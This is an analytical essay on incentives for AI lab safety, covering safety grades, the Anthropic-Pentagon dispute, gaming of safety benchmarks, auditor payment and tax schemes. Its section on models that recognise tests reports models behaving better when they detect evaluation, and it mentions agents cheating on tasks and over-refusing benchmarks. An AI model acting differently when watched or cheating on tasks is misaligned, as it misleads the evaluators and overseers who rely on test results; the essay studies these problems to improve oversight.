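| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | F |
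| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | D− | F |

The grades show little sign of a race to the top. Among the eight companies that also appeared in the winter edition, one grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. The best grade in the first edition was Anthropic's C, and the best grade has risen one step in the roughly year and a half since. Small changes mean little because the editions differ in their companies, reviewers and indicators, but the gap between the most and least careful companies is still large.

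Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a company changed its conduct because of its grade. The best candidate is Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated frameworks as deadlines under American and European law approached, so Meta may have been responding more to the law than to the index. Z.ai has appeared in every edition of the index and still has not published a framework.

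A common objection is that such grades reward companies for publishing documents. All nine companies have a higher grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. The institute also lists ways to improve a score "with relatively modest effort", and its first suggestion for the three Chinese companies and Mistral is to publish a safety framework. A company could do that without changing its models. The institute itself warns that what companies say is an unreliable guide to what they do.

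Written promises have some value because outsiders can compare them with what a company later does. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening promises to pause development, and could do so only because the promises were public. But Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade rose, so companies apparently lost less credit for weakening a promise than they had gained for making it.

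### What users did when two labs disagreed

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 gives the clearest evidence on whether the public will reward a lab for restraint. Anthropic refused to give the military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI took over the Pentagon work in a deal worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

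Users reacted within a day. The number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to Sensor Tower data reported in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). A typical daily change is 9%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). American downloads of Anthropic's app, Claude, rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling over the two days. ChatGPT downloads fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

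Claude was already growing before the dispute with the Pentagon, so some of its growth would have happened anyway. 9to5Mac reported that the app entered the top ten on Apple's American store on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to an Anthropic spokesperson cited in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, the app had been 42nd on 8 February, and paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

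The boycott was also small compared with the number of people using ChatGPT. The organising group, QuitGPT, claimed 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared a post. Even the full 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of OpenAI's more than 900 million weekly users.

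To cover its $1.3 billion loss from the tests in the first example, the lab would need about 5.4 million extra subscribers to switch to it for a year. This assumes that each pays $20 a month, and it ignores the cost of serving them. That is more than a tenth of the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February. The 2026 boycott probably fell well short of that size, though one that large is conceivable.

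OpenAI responded to the pressure, and this kind of response is the part of the race to the top that is hardest to find elsewhere. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* reports that Sam Altman announced added protections against surveillance and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not get access without a change to the contract. He later called the timing of the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. The pressure changed some of the contract's terms, but OpenAI kept the contract.

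Anthropic's stand hurt its business with a different customer, the government. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other risks the company sees in its public positions, including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions for its staff. A reputation for caution can therefore attract some buyers and drive away others, including a government that can punish a company in ways an ordinary customer can't.

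The dispute's effect on Anthropic's long-run profits is unknown. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the business effect unclear at the time, and the company's growth since then has had many other causes. Anthropic had mostly focused on selling to businesses and software developers, who may care more about whether a model works. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 45% over three months, to $16.8 billion, a slower rate than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when its models were less competitive in practical use. That is one commentator's reading, but it fits a market in which customers will leave a careful lab for a better product.

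We can also learn little about safety testing from the dispute. Anyone could understand surveillance and autonomous weapons, and both companies announced their positions, but users can't see how good a lab's tests are.

### Staff who join, and staff who leave

Employees know more than customers about a lab's precautions, and a frontier lab can't easily replace its best researchers. Anthropic began with seven people who left OpenAI in 2021, mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community.

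This advantage could be worth a lot of money. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If a reputation for safety let it pay each of them $100,000 a year less than a rival would have to, it would save $500 million a year, more than a third of the cost of the tests in the first example. The $100,000 is invented, and there is no good estimate of the real figure. Anthropic's success in hiring may also have causes unrelated to safety, such as its rapidly rising share value.

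A lab can also use its reputation for safety to race faster, because people who join for that reason may end up making its models more capable. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, and resigned in September. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote that the staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, they believed that no rival would be as responsible, so the best hope was for Anthropic to win.

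Anthropic responded to Coxon by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The resignation drew wide attention but did not visibly slow the company or stop it from selling shares two months later.

A resignation is more credible than a customer's complaint, because the person leaving has seen the work and usually gives up money. But each departure removes someone who might have argued for caution inside the company. Employees have more power when they leave, or threaten to leave, as a group. After the Pentagon dispute began, more than 600 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to WrittenlyHub, though signing a letter is much easier than quitting.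 The biggest collective action by staff at a frontier lab worked against caution, when OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023.

### Investors, and a statement against safety branding

Share prices are so far weak evidence of how investors judge safety. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 2026, so there was no market price to react to the Pentagon dispute or Coxon's resignation. AI is one of many things that move the share price of a company like Google. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual error. Investors may have been punishing an ordinary accident, but they were also afraid that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and punishing a company for being behind gives it a reason to hurry.

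The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics challenged its reputation for safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several prominent AI safety researchers. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed it.

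The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers added in an accompanying announcement that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

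Anthropic's public position remained the race to the top. In an article ten days later on the company's split with the safety movement, a spokesperson told Nolan that it remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. The reply is about the company's intentions, while the statement is mostly about its conduct. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, makes a related argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under the name So8res (2026). He argues that a company that builds dangerous technology because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the race.

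Investors did not seem to mind the statement, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price. The company's value has since fallen back towards $1 trillion, but no evidence links the fall to the statement. Even a lasting drop would not let outside shareholders force a change, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A drop would matter more because it would affect employees who are paid in shares and make raising money more expensive.

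The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the statement, four months after the institute had ranked Anthropic first. The two judgements are compatible, since a company can get the best of nine grades with a C+ and still be far from safe. But the statement singles out the company that talks most about safety, while xAI, which had just received an F, faced no comparable campaign. If critics punish labs more for breaking promises than for making none, labs may promise less. The same criticism also makes promises more believable, because a lab that expects embarrassment for breaking a promise has a reason to keep it.

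### When a reputation changes what a lab does

People who have no access to a lab can learn about its safety from journalists and reviewers, which lets its reputation depend on how safe it is. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca et al., 2025) simulates developers, who choose whether to make safe products, and users, who choose whether to adopt them. Both groups copy successful behaviour. In the simulations, media reports can lead developers to make safe products even without a government regulator, but not if the reports are unreliable or if following them or making products safe costs too much.

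A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a share m of customers buy a model only if a reviewer calls it safe. The reviewer is right with probability q, whether the model is safe or unsafe, and the lab would earn V if every customer bought. A safe model wins those customers with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so being safe is worth an extra

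m × V × (2q − 1)

Let V be $10 billion. If 20% of customers follow a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, being safe brings in $1.6 billion, which covers the $1.3 billion loss in the first example. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, being safe brings in $0.8 billion and the lab skips the tests. The result is the same if the reviewer is right 90% of the time but only 10% of customers follow the reviewer. If the reviewer is right only half the time, being safe brings in nothing, however many customers follow the advice.

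In the Pentagon dispute, q was close to 1, because both companies had said publicly what they would do. Users could switch easily, since they could download another good chatbot for free. Switching is harder for a business that has built Claude Code into its software pipelines. For the quality of a lab's safety tests, q is much lower, and a grade based largely on published documents may raise it only a little.

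Customers usually react only after a failure, but staff and inspectors can object before a release. This makes them more useful against catastrophic risk, provided that outsiders believe them and the company would find them hard to replace. Over several decades, attention to safety may also fade. When most products seem safe, checking them is rarely worth the trouble, so a careless lab can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

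Large buyers could make reputation matter more by writing safety demands into their contracts. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI can ask to see a lab's test results and make payment depend on them, which a subscriber paying $20 a month can't do. As with investors, several such banks would have more leverage together. But each bank would mainly ask for tests of failures that could hurt it, so someone else would have to ask for tests of other failures.

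## How can rewards for safety avoid being gamed?

When a bank bases its payment on a lab's test results, and the lab can improve those results more cheaply than it can make its model safer, the lab has a reason to improve the results instead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to what it stood for once it earns people money.

Funders can measure a lab's effort, its processes or its outcomes, and a lab can inflate all three.

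| What the reward pays for | Examples | How a lab can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Safety staff, spending, computing | Relabel capability work as safety work |
| Process | Tests run, reports published | Choose easy tests, set its own pass mark |
| Outcome | Incidents, how models behave | Hide incidents, train the model for the test |

A lab's effort is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it goes towards safety. Training on human feedback, for example, improves both capability and safety, so a lab could report the whole cost as safety spending. Even money that is really spent on safety may achieve little. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises a model in which labs divide their resources between safety and performance. In this model, subsidies that labs could use only for safety research were much less cost-effective than subsidies for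 labs whose plans an auditor had certified as reaching a set level of safety.

Rewards for process can penalize developers for being cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how leading developers assess new models before release against thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although its tests hadn't clearly shown that it had. A reward for staying below the threshold would have given Anthropic a reason to treat the model as below it. The Future of Life Institute's grades have a related weakness because they depend heavily on what companies publish.

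Rewarding outcomes comes closest to paying for what the public wants, but the worst outcomes are too rare to show how safe a lab is. A lab with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through twenty years without one, compared with 98% for a lab with a 0.1% annual chance. After two decades without a disaster, a funder would still have almost no evidence about which of these labs it was paying.

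### When capability passes for safety

Because catastrophes are rare, most attempts to measure safety use benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything different from capability. The study combined each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It then correlated the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. In the results below, a positive number means that more capable models looked safer.

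| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Social bias | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

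The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS tracked general capability more closely than capability tests typically tracked each other. A lab could train a larger model, as it would have done anyway, and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may mislead fewer people. But a reward based on TruthfulQA would mostly have paid labs for capability work. The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject. Ren and colleagues scored calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, with two formulas. One had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other had 20.1%.

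Labs could also choose which tests to report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models by March 2024.

Newer results look different, partly because researchers now test behaviour more than knowledge. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors and found that five of the newer models broke rules less often and four broke them more often. On tests like these, a lab can't count on a more capable model to raise its safety score.

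A lab can still exploit the way a benchmark awards points. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the main metric, better than five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a harmful task as safe if the model tries to do it and fails, so a model can earn points by being incompetent.

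The choice of benchmark also affects which model looks safest. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues ran on three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it got only 4% of them right. Both results can be correct because the benchmarks measure different behaviour, but a lab that picks its own benchmark can usually find one that makes its model look safe.

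Refusal rates are also a poor basis for rewarding labs. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how models respond to biology questions with different levels of danger. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, so its lab would have earned the largest reward, but the model could barely tell dangerous questions from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and was better at telling the dangerous questions from the harmless ones.

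### What the Artificial Analysis index measures

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index meant to help buyers choose between them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. Refusals count for more, but a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. Four of the five tests are public. The company developed the fifth to check whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks to get around their refusals.

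The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons capable of mass casualties. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It also leaves deception, sycophancy and malicious use of software tools for later versions. The index doesn't measure how a lab behaves, so a buyer can't use it to find out whether the lab spent three days or three months testing.

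The index is a better basis for a reward than a simple refusal rate, but a lab can practise on the public tests. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the accompanying list of risks, and both also build models. Their involvement doesn't make the list wrong, but a government that tied funding to the list would want people who don't sell models to decide on future changes.

### Models that recognise tests

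A lab's test scores may mislead even if the lab doesn't cheat. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the model, a random test was rated as more test-like than a random real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model may not notice a test unless someone asks.

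The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But Bharadwaj describes research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open models mentioned tests more often, and this made them look safer than they were. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic weakened internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

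Models also differ a lot in how often they spot a safety test and adjust their answers. In tests by Neo Research, Kimi K2.6 did so 60% of the time, compared with 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. Its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 60% of tests, so its measured rate is 4%. A funder who pays for lower measured failure rates would pay for a 50% reduction, even though the model's behaviour in real use hadn't improved.

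The lab itself might also wrongly believe that its model has improved. If its engineers keep whichever version of a model scores best, they will sometimes select better behaviour and sometimes better recognition of tests, and they can't tell which from the score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That is the right response, but an evaluator whose fee depends on delivering a verdict would lose money by declining.

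### How to pay the checkers

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a system of regulatory markets, in which private companies would do much of the checking:

1. The government sets targets for safety.
2. It licenses private regulators, which develop their own ways of checking whether AI companies meet the targets.
3. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and obey it. Depending on the system, the regulator could impose fines, require audits or revoke a company's licence.

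Regulators would compete for clients, which could lead them to invent better and cheaper tests than a government department would, but they might also compete by being lenient. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay regulators to be careful. It extends the race model of Han and colleagues, in which companies can skip precautions to move faster.

Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see its choice before they decide how safe to be. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct. Vigilant payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe conduct.

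In their main example, careful checking costs 1 and the payment is 1.2. A careful checker catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. The checker's profit depends on how the companies behave:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the checker is careful | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
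| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties for catching unsafe conduct fail because careful checking deters that conduct, which leaves the checker nothing to catch. If companies are safe only when someone is watching carefully, a careful checker spends 1 and earns nothing. It does better by becoming lax, and the companies then stop taking precautions. A bigger bounty doesn't help, since a careful checker still can't collect it. With vigilant payment, a careful checker earns 0.2 for keeping the companies safe, while a lax one loses its payment.

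The table also shows two problems with vigilant payment. If every company is safe regardless, a lax checker keeps the full 1.2, so checkers may become complacent and unsafe conduct can return. If every company is unsafe regardless, a careful checker loses 0.57, because it keeps its payment only if it catches both companies in a competing pair. Careful checking would be worthwhile in such an industry only if the payment exceeded about 2.8. Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can also lead to overregulation, but find that this matters much less when AI could do great harm to outsiders.

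Finding out what the checker missed is a harder problem. The table assumes that the government always succeeds. If it finds out only half the time, the payment has to be more than 2 before careful checking beats lax checking in the first row. If it finds out one time in five, the payment has to be more than 5. The government therefore needs its own skilled inspectors. It could also test the checkers without waiting for an accident, by giving them models with planted faults and seeing who finds them.

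### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a lab for its income has a reason to please the lab. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House Accord will face the same pressure if the companies can choose and replace them.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides strong evidence that this can be fixed. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had some factories' pollution auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, instead of letting the factories choose and pay their own. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then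 polluted less. Random assignment and central payment would work in the same way for safety assessments of AI models, although these are harder to repeat than a chimney reading.

Requiring every lab to join a single regulator could also stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor. American stockbrokers must belong to FINRA, a private body that they fund and the government supervises. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a similar body for AI, which could require expert testing before every release. Industry funding would let it pay market salaries, which a government agency would struggle to do. A lab couldn't take its fees to a more lenient body, and its competitors would have to follow the same rules.

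But under this proposal every member company would sit on the board alongside independent directors, and staff on loan from the labs could help write the audit rules. Each lab wants the body to be strict with its rivals, but all of them save money if it is lenient with everyone. Mark accepts that the industry could capture the body and replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. That is fair, but a formal body may also make weak rules look respectable. A majority of independent directors and a ban on staff returning straight to a lab would reduce the risk. Insurers have a different reason to inspect carefully, because they pay if something goes wrong.

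Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says outside evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless. A lab can make any auditor less effective by restricting this access, so a reward should depend on the lab granting it.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

A reward for having few incidents is also a reward for not reporting them. Suppose reporting a serious incident costs a lab $50 million in lost business. If the lab stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the incident is discovered, in which case the lab loses the same $50 million plus a fine for hiding it. A lab that cares only about money will report only if the fine is more than $450 million. If the chance of discovery is 50%, a fine of just over $50 million is enough.

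Protecting whistleblowers is a cheap way to raise that chance, because employees often know about an incident before any inspector does. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone whose savings are in the lab's shares. The US securities regulator also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Such a bounty avoids the trap in Bova and colleagues' model, because employees can see what is happening at work without investing in detection.

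Incident reports are more useful if a lab doesn't lose its safety reward for making them. A funder can ignore the number of incidents reported and pay the lab for disclosing and fixing them quickly, while still penalizing concealment.

### Making a reward harder to game

A reward should depend on several measures, because improving one can make another worse. Stanford HAI reports that training methods aimed at one goal, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently set back others. How the funder combines the measures also matters. Suppose a model scores 80 for refusing straightforward harmful requests and 40 for resisting determined attackers, and raising the first score costs the lab a tenth as much as raising the second. The lab will work only on straightforward requests if the funder pays for the average, but it will have to work on resisting attackers if the funder pays for the lower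 score.

To avoid paying for capability, a funder can compare each model's safety score with those of equally capable models. This works for a benchmark like TruthfulQA, but where risk grows with capability, a lab could beat its peers and still release a more dangerous model than it did last year. The reward therefore also needs a fixed minimum standard.

Keeping some tests secret makes it harder to train for them. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that 60% of its main capability index now uses private questions or answers. Four of the five tests in its safety index are still public. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its safety questions private and also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs.

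Secret tests become less reliable with use, because a lab can see the questions that evaluators send to its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic says it uses settings that prevent it from storing outside evaluators' tests. A funder could require this of every lab and replace the questions regularly. A model may still recognise that a new test is a test, so evaluators should also check how models behave in real use, while protecting users' privacy.

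The case against bounties applies when they are a checker's only income. A government can pay its checkers for vigilance and also offer bounties to outside researchers, since even a careful lab will miss some faults. Bounties should go only to people who couldn't have created the fault themselves, or someone will plant faults to collect the money.

Finally, a funder can hold back part of the reward until more is known. The lab in the first example needs $1.3 billion to make three months of testing worthwhile. Suppose it gets half now and half in five years, provided nobody has found a serious fault that the tests should have caught. At the yearly weight of 0.855 used earlier, which allows for the race ending first, the delayed half would have to rise from $0.65 billion to $1.42 billion. If the money sits in a separate account that pays out even if the race has ended, only the 5% discount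 rate applies, and the delayed half would have to be $0.84 billion.

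## Can taxes, subsidies and prizes tilt the race?

A government that can roughly tell careful labs from careless ones can help the first group or hold back the second. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare the two approaches in the near-prize race described earlier. The prize and the speeds are the same, but the new version adds two kinds of team that always play SAFE:

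- A punishing team slows down a rival that has just played UNSAFE, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it.
- A rewarding team speeds up a rival that has just played SAFE, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff.

Either action also slows the team that takes it. In one of the paper's examples, a rewarding team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 units to its rival's. If the risk of disaster for an UNSAFE team is 60%, the formulas give these payoffs per round:

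| | Against SAFE | Against UNSAFE | Against rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 51 | 1 | 401 |
| UNSAFE | 61 | 31 | 61 |
| Rewarding | 1 | 1 | 126 |

One kind of team tends to displace another if it earns more against an equal mix of the two. UNSAFE teams displace plain SAFE ones, earning an average of 46 against 26. Rewarding teams displace UNSAFE ones, earning 63 against 46. But plain SAFE teams then displace rewarding teams, because plain SAFE teams accept help and give none, and the cycle starts again. Rewarding teams are therefore rare at any one time, though they repeatedly break up populations of UNSAFE teams.

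Each incentive lowers the risk at which careful teams start to displace UNSAFE ones:

| Incentive | Risk of disaster needed |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Punishment that takes away three-quarters of an UNSAFE team's speed | 56% |
| The reward above | 44% |
| Punishment that stops an UNSAFE team completely | 33% |

In both punishment rows, the punishing team loses as much speed as its target. Punishment can work even when the losses are equal, but a reward works only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses.

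Punishment can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low and punishing takes little from the punisher. At a 10% risk, two UNSAFE teams earn 69 a round each, while two SAFE teams earn 51. Suppose a punishing team can take 1 unit of speed from an UNSAFE rival while losing 0.1 itself. It then wins the race, and in an equal mix of the two, punishing teams average 71 and UNSAFE teams 35. Punishing teams take over, and everyone ends up earning 51, about a quarter less than when all teams were UNSAFE. Rewards don't do this, because plain SAFE teams displace the rewarding ones and UNSAFE teams then displace the SAFE ones. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how big the risk is, and sanctions when it is clearly high.

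That advice suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophic risk, since this version of the model also leaves out harm to outsiders. Rewards also shorten the race, because two rewarding teams move at 2.5 times the normal SAFE speed and finish in 40 rounds instead of 100. Han and colleagues treat this as a benefit, but in Gan's model a shorter race would leave less time to learn about safety.

### A tax on releasing too early

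Economists usually recommend correcting an externality with a tax on each product equal to the harm it does to others. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, finds that this only partly works in a race. In the paper, two firms decide when to release an AI model that gets better and safer with time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market.

Qi gives formulas for an example but no numbers. Suppose a model's quality after t years of development is 1 − e^(−t), the first firm gets 60% of the market, and both firms discount the future by 10% a year. The harm from releasing is (1 − quality)², where 1 is the value of the whole market for a perfect model. The first release then comes after:

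| Situation | Months of development |
|---|---|
| One firm with no rival, no tax | 29 |
| Two rivals, no tax | 9 |
| Two rivals, tax equal to the harm | 14 |
| Best for everyone | 32 |

The tax makes each firm take into account the harm it causes, but a firm can still win customers by releasing just before its rival. In this example, firms hurry mostly to win those customers. Qi finds that a tax combined with a minimum standard for release can get the timing right. To set the tax, the government also has to know how harmful a model will be before anyone has used it, and a lab that skips its safety tests hasn't produced that information.

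### Tax credits for safety

American politicians may reject any measure that seems to slow American companies in a race with China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review*, start from this problem and propose working through the tax code, with three main measures:

1. Companies would get a tax credit for safety research. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, lists alignment research, testing against attacks and staff training among the costs that would qualify.
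2. People and businesses that buy AI products meeting recognised safety standards would get a credit too, like buyers of efficient appliances.
3. Developers of unsafe systems would pay a surcharge and return tax benefits they had already received. The government would spend the money on independent safety research.

A research credit would do little to change the lab's decision in the first example. Its tests cost $100 million in staff and computing, so a 25% credit would pay $25 million and reduce its loss from $1.3 billion to $1.275 billion. Even a 100% credit would leave a loss of $1.2 billion, because nearly all of the loss comes from delay. Credits are better suited to research that doesn't delay a release.

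The credit for buyers is better targeted, since a lab would benefit only if its product were certified. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests a rate of perhaps 10%. If half of that reached the lab through higher prices or extra sales, $26 billion of eligible sales would bring it the missing $1.3 billion. But a 10% credit on everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell would cost about $10.5 billion a year at August's revenue, minus the portion for sales abroad. The credit would also enlarge the market the labs are racing to win, and it would reward safety only as well as the certificate measures it.

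Taking back past benefits is a weak threat. A lab that had received $25 million a year for ten years could lose $250 million. That might influence how it handles ordinary accidents, but in a disaster the lab could already lose everything it has. Narotzki reports that the draft acknowledges other problems, including that tax officials lack expertise in AI and that companies might move abroad.

### What ordinary research credits show

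Governments have subsidised research through the tax system for decades, so there is evidence on how companies respond. In a 2002 study of nine rich countries over 19 years, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen estimated that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 1% in the short run and nearly 10% in the long run. If safety research responds in the same way, a tax credit would increase it only slightly in a race that ends in two years, but much more in one that lasts twenty.

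Some of the extra research that companies report to get tax breaks is other spending relabelled. China cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and a 2021 study by Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the research they reported was relabelled. A safety credit would probably be easier to abuse, because even experts struggle to separate safety research from capability research. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would offer a 25% credit for research in eight areas. One is "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", which could describe much of the work of making a chatbot pleasant to use.

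Arbel replies that labs already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so designing elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But a lab could simply relabel some of the work it had already planned. The proposal's requirement that companies publish the research they claim for is a better safeguard, because outsiders could then object to mislabelled work. The requirement might also deter some companies from claiming, since their rivals could use the results.

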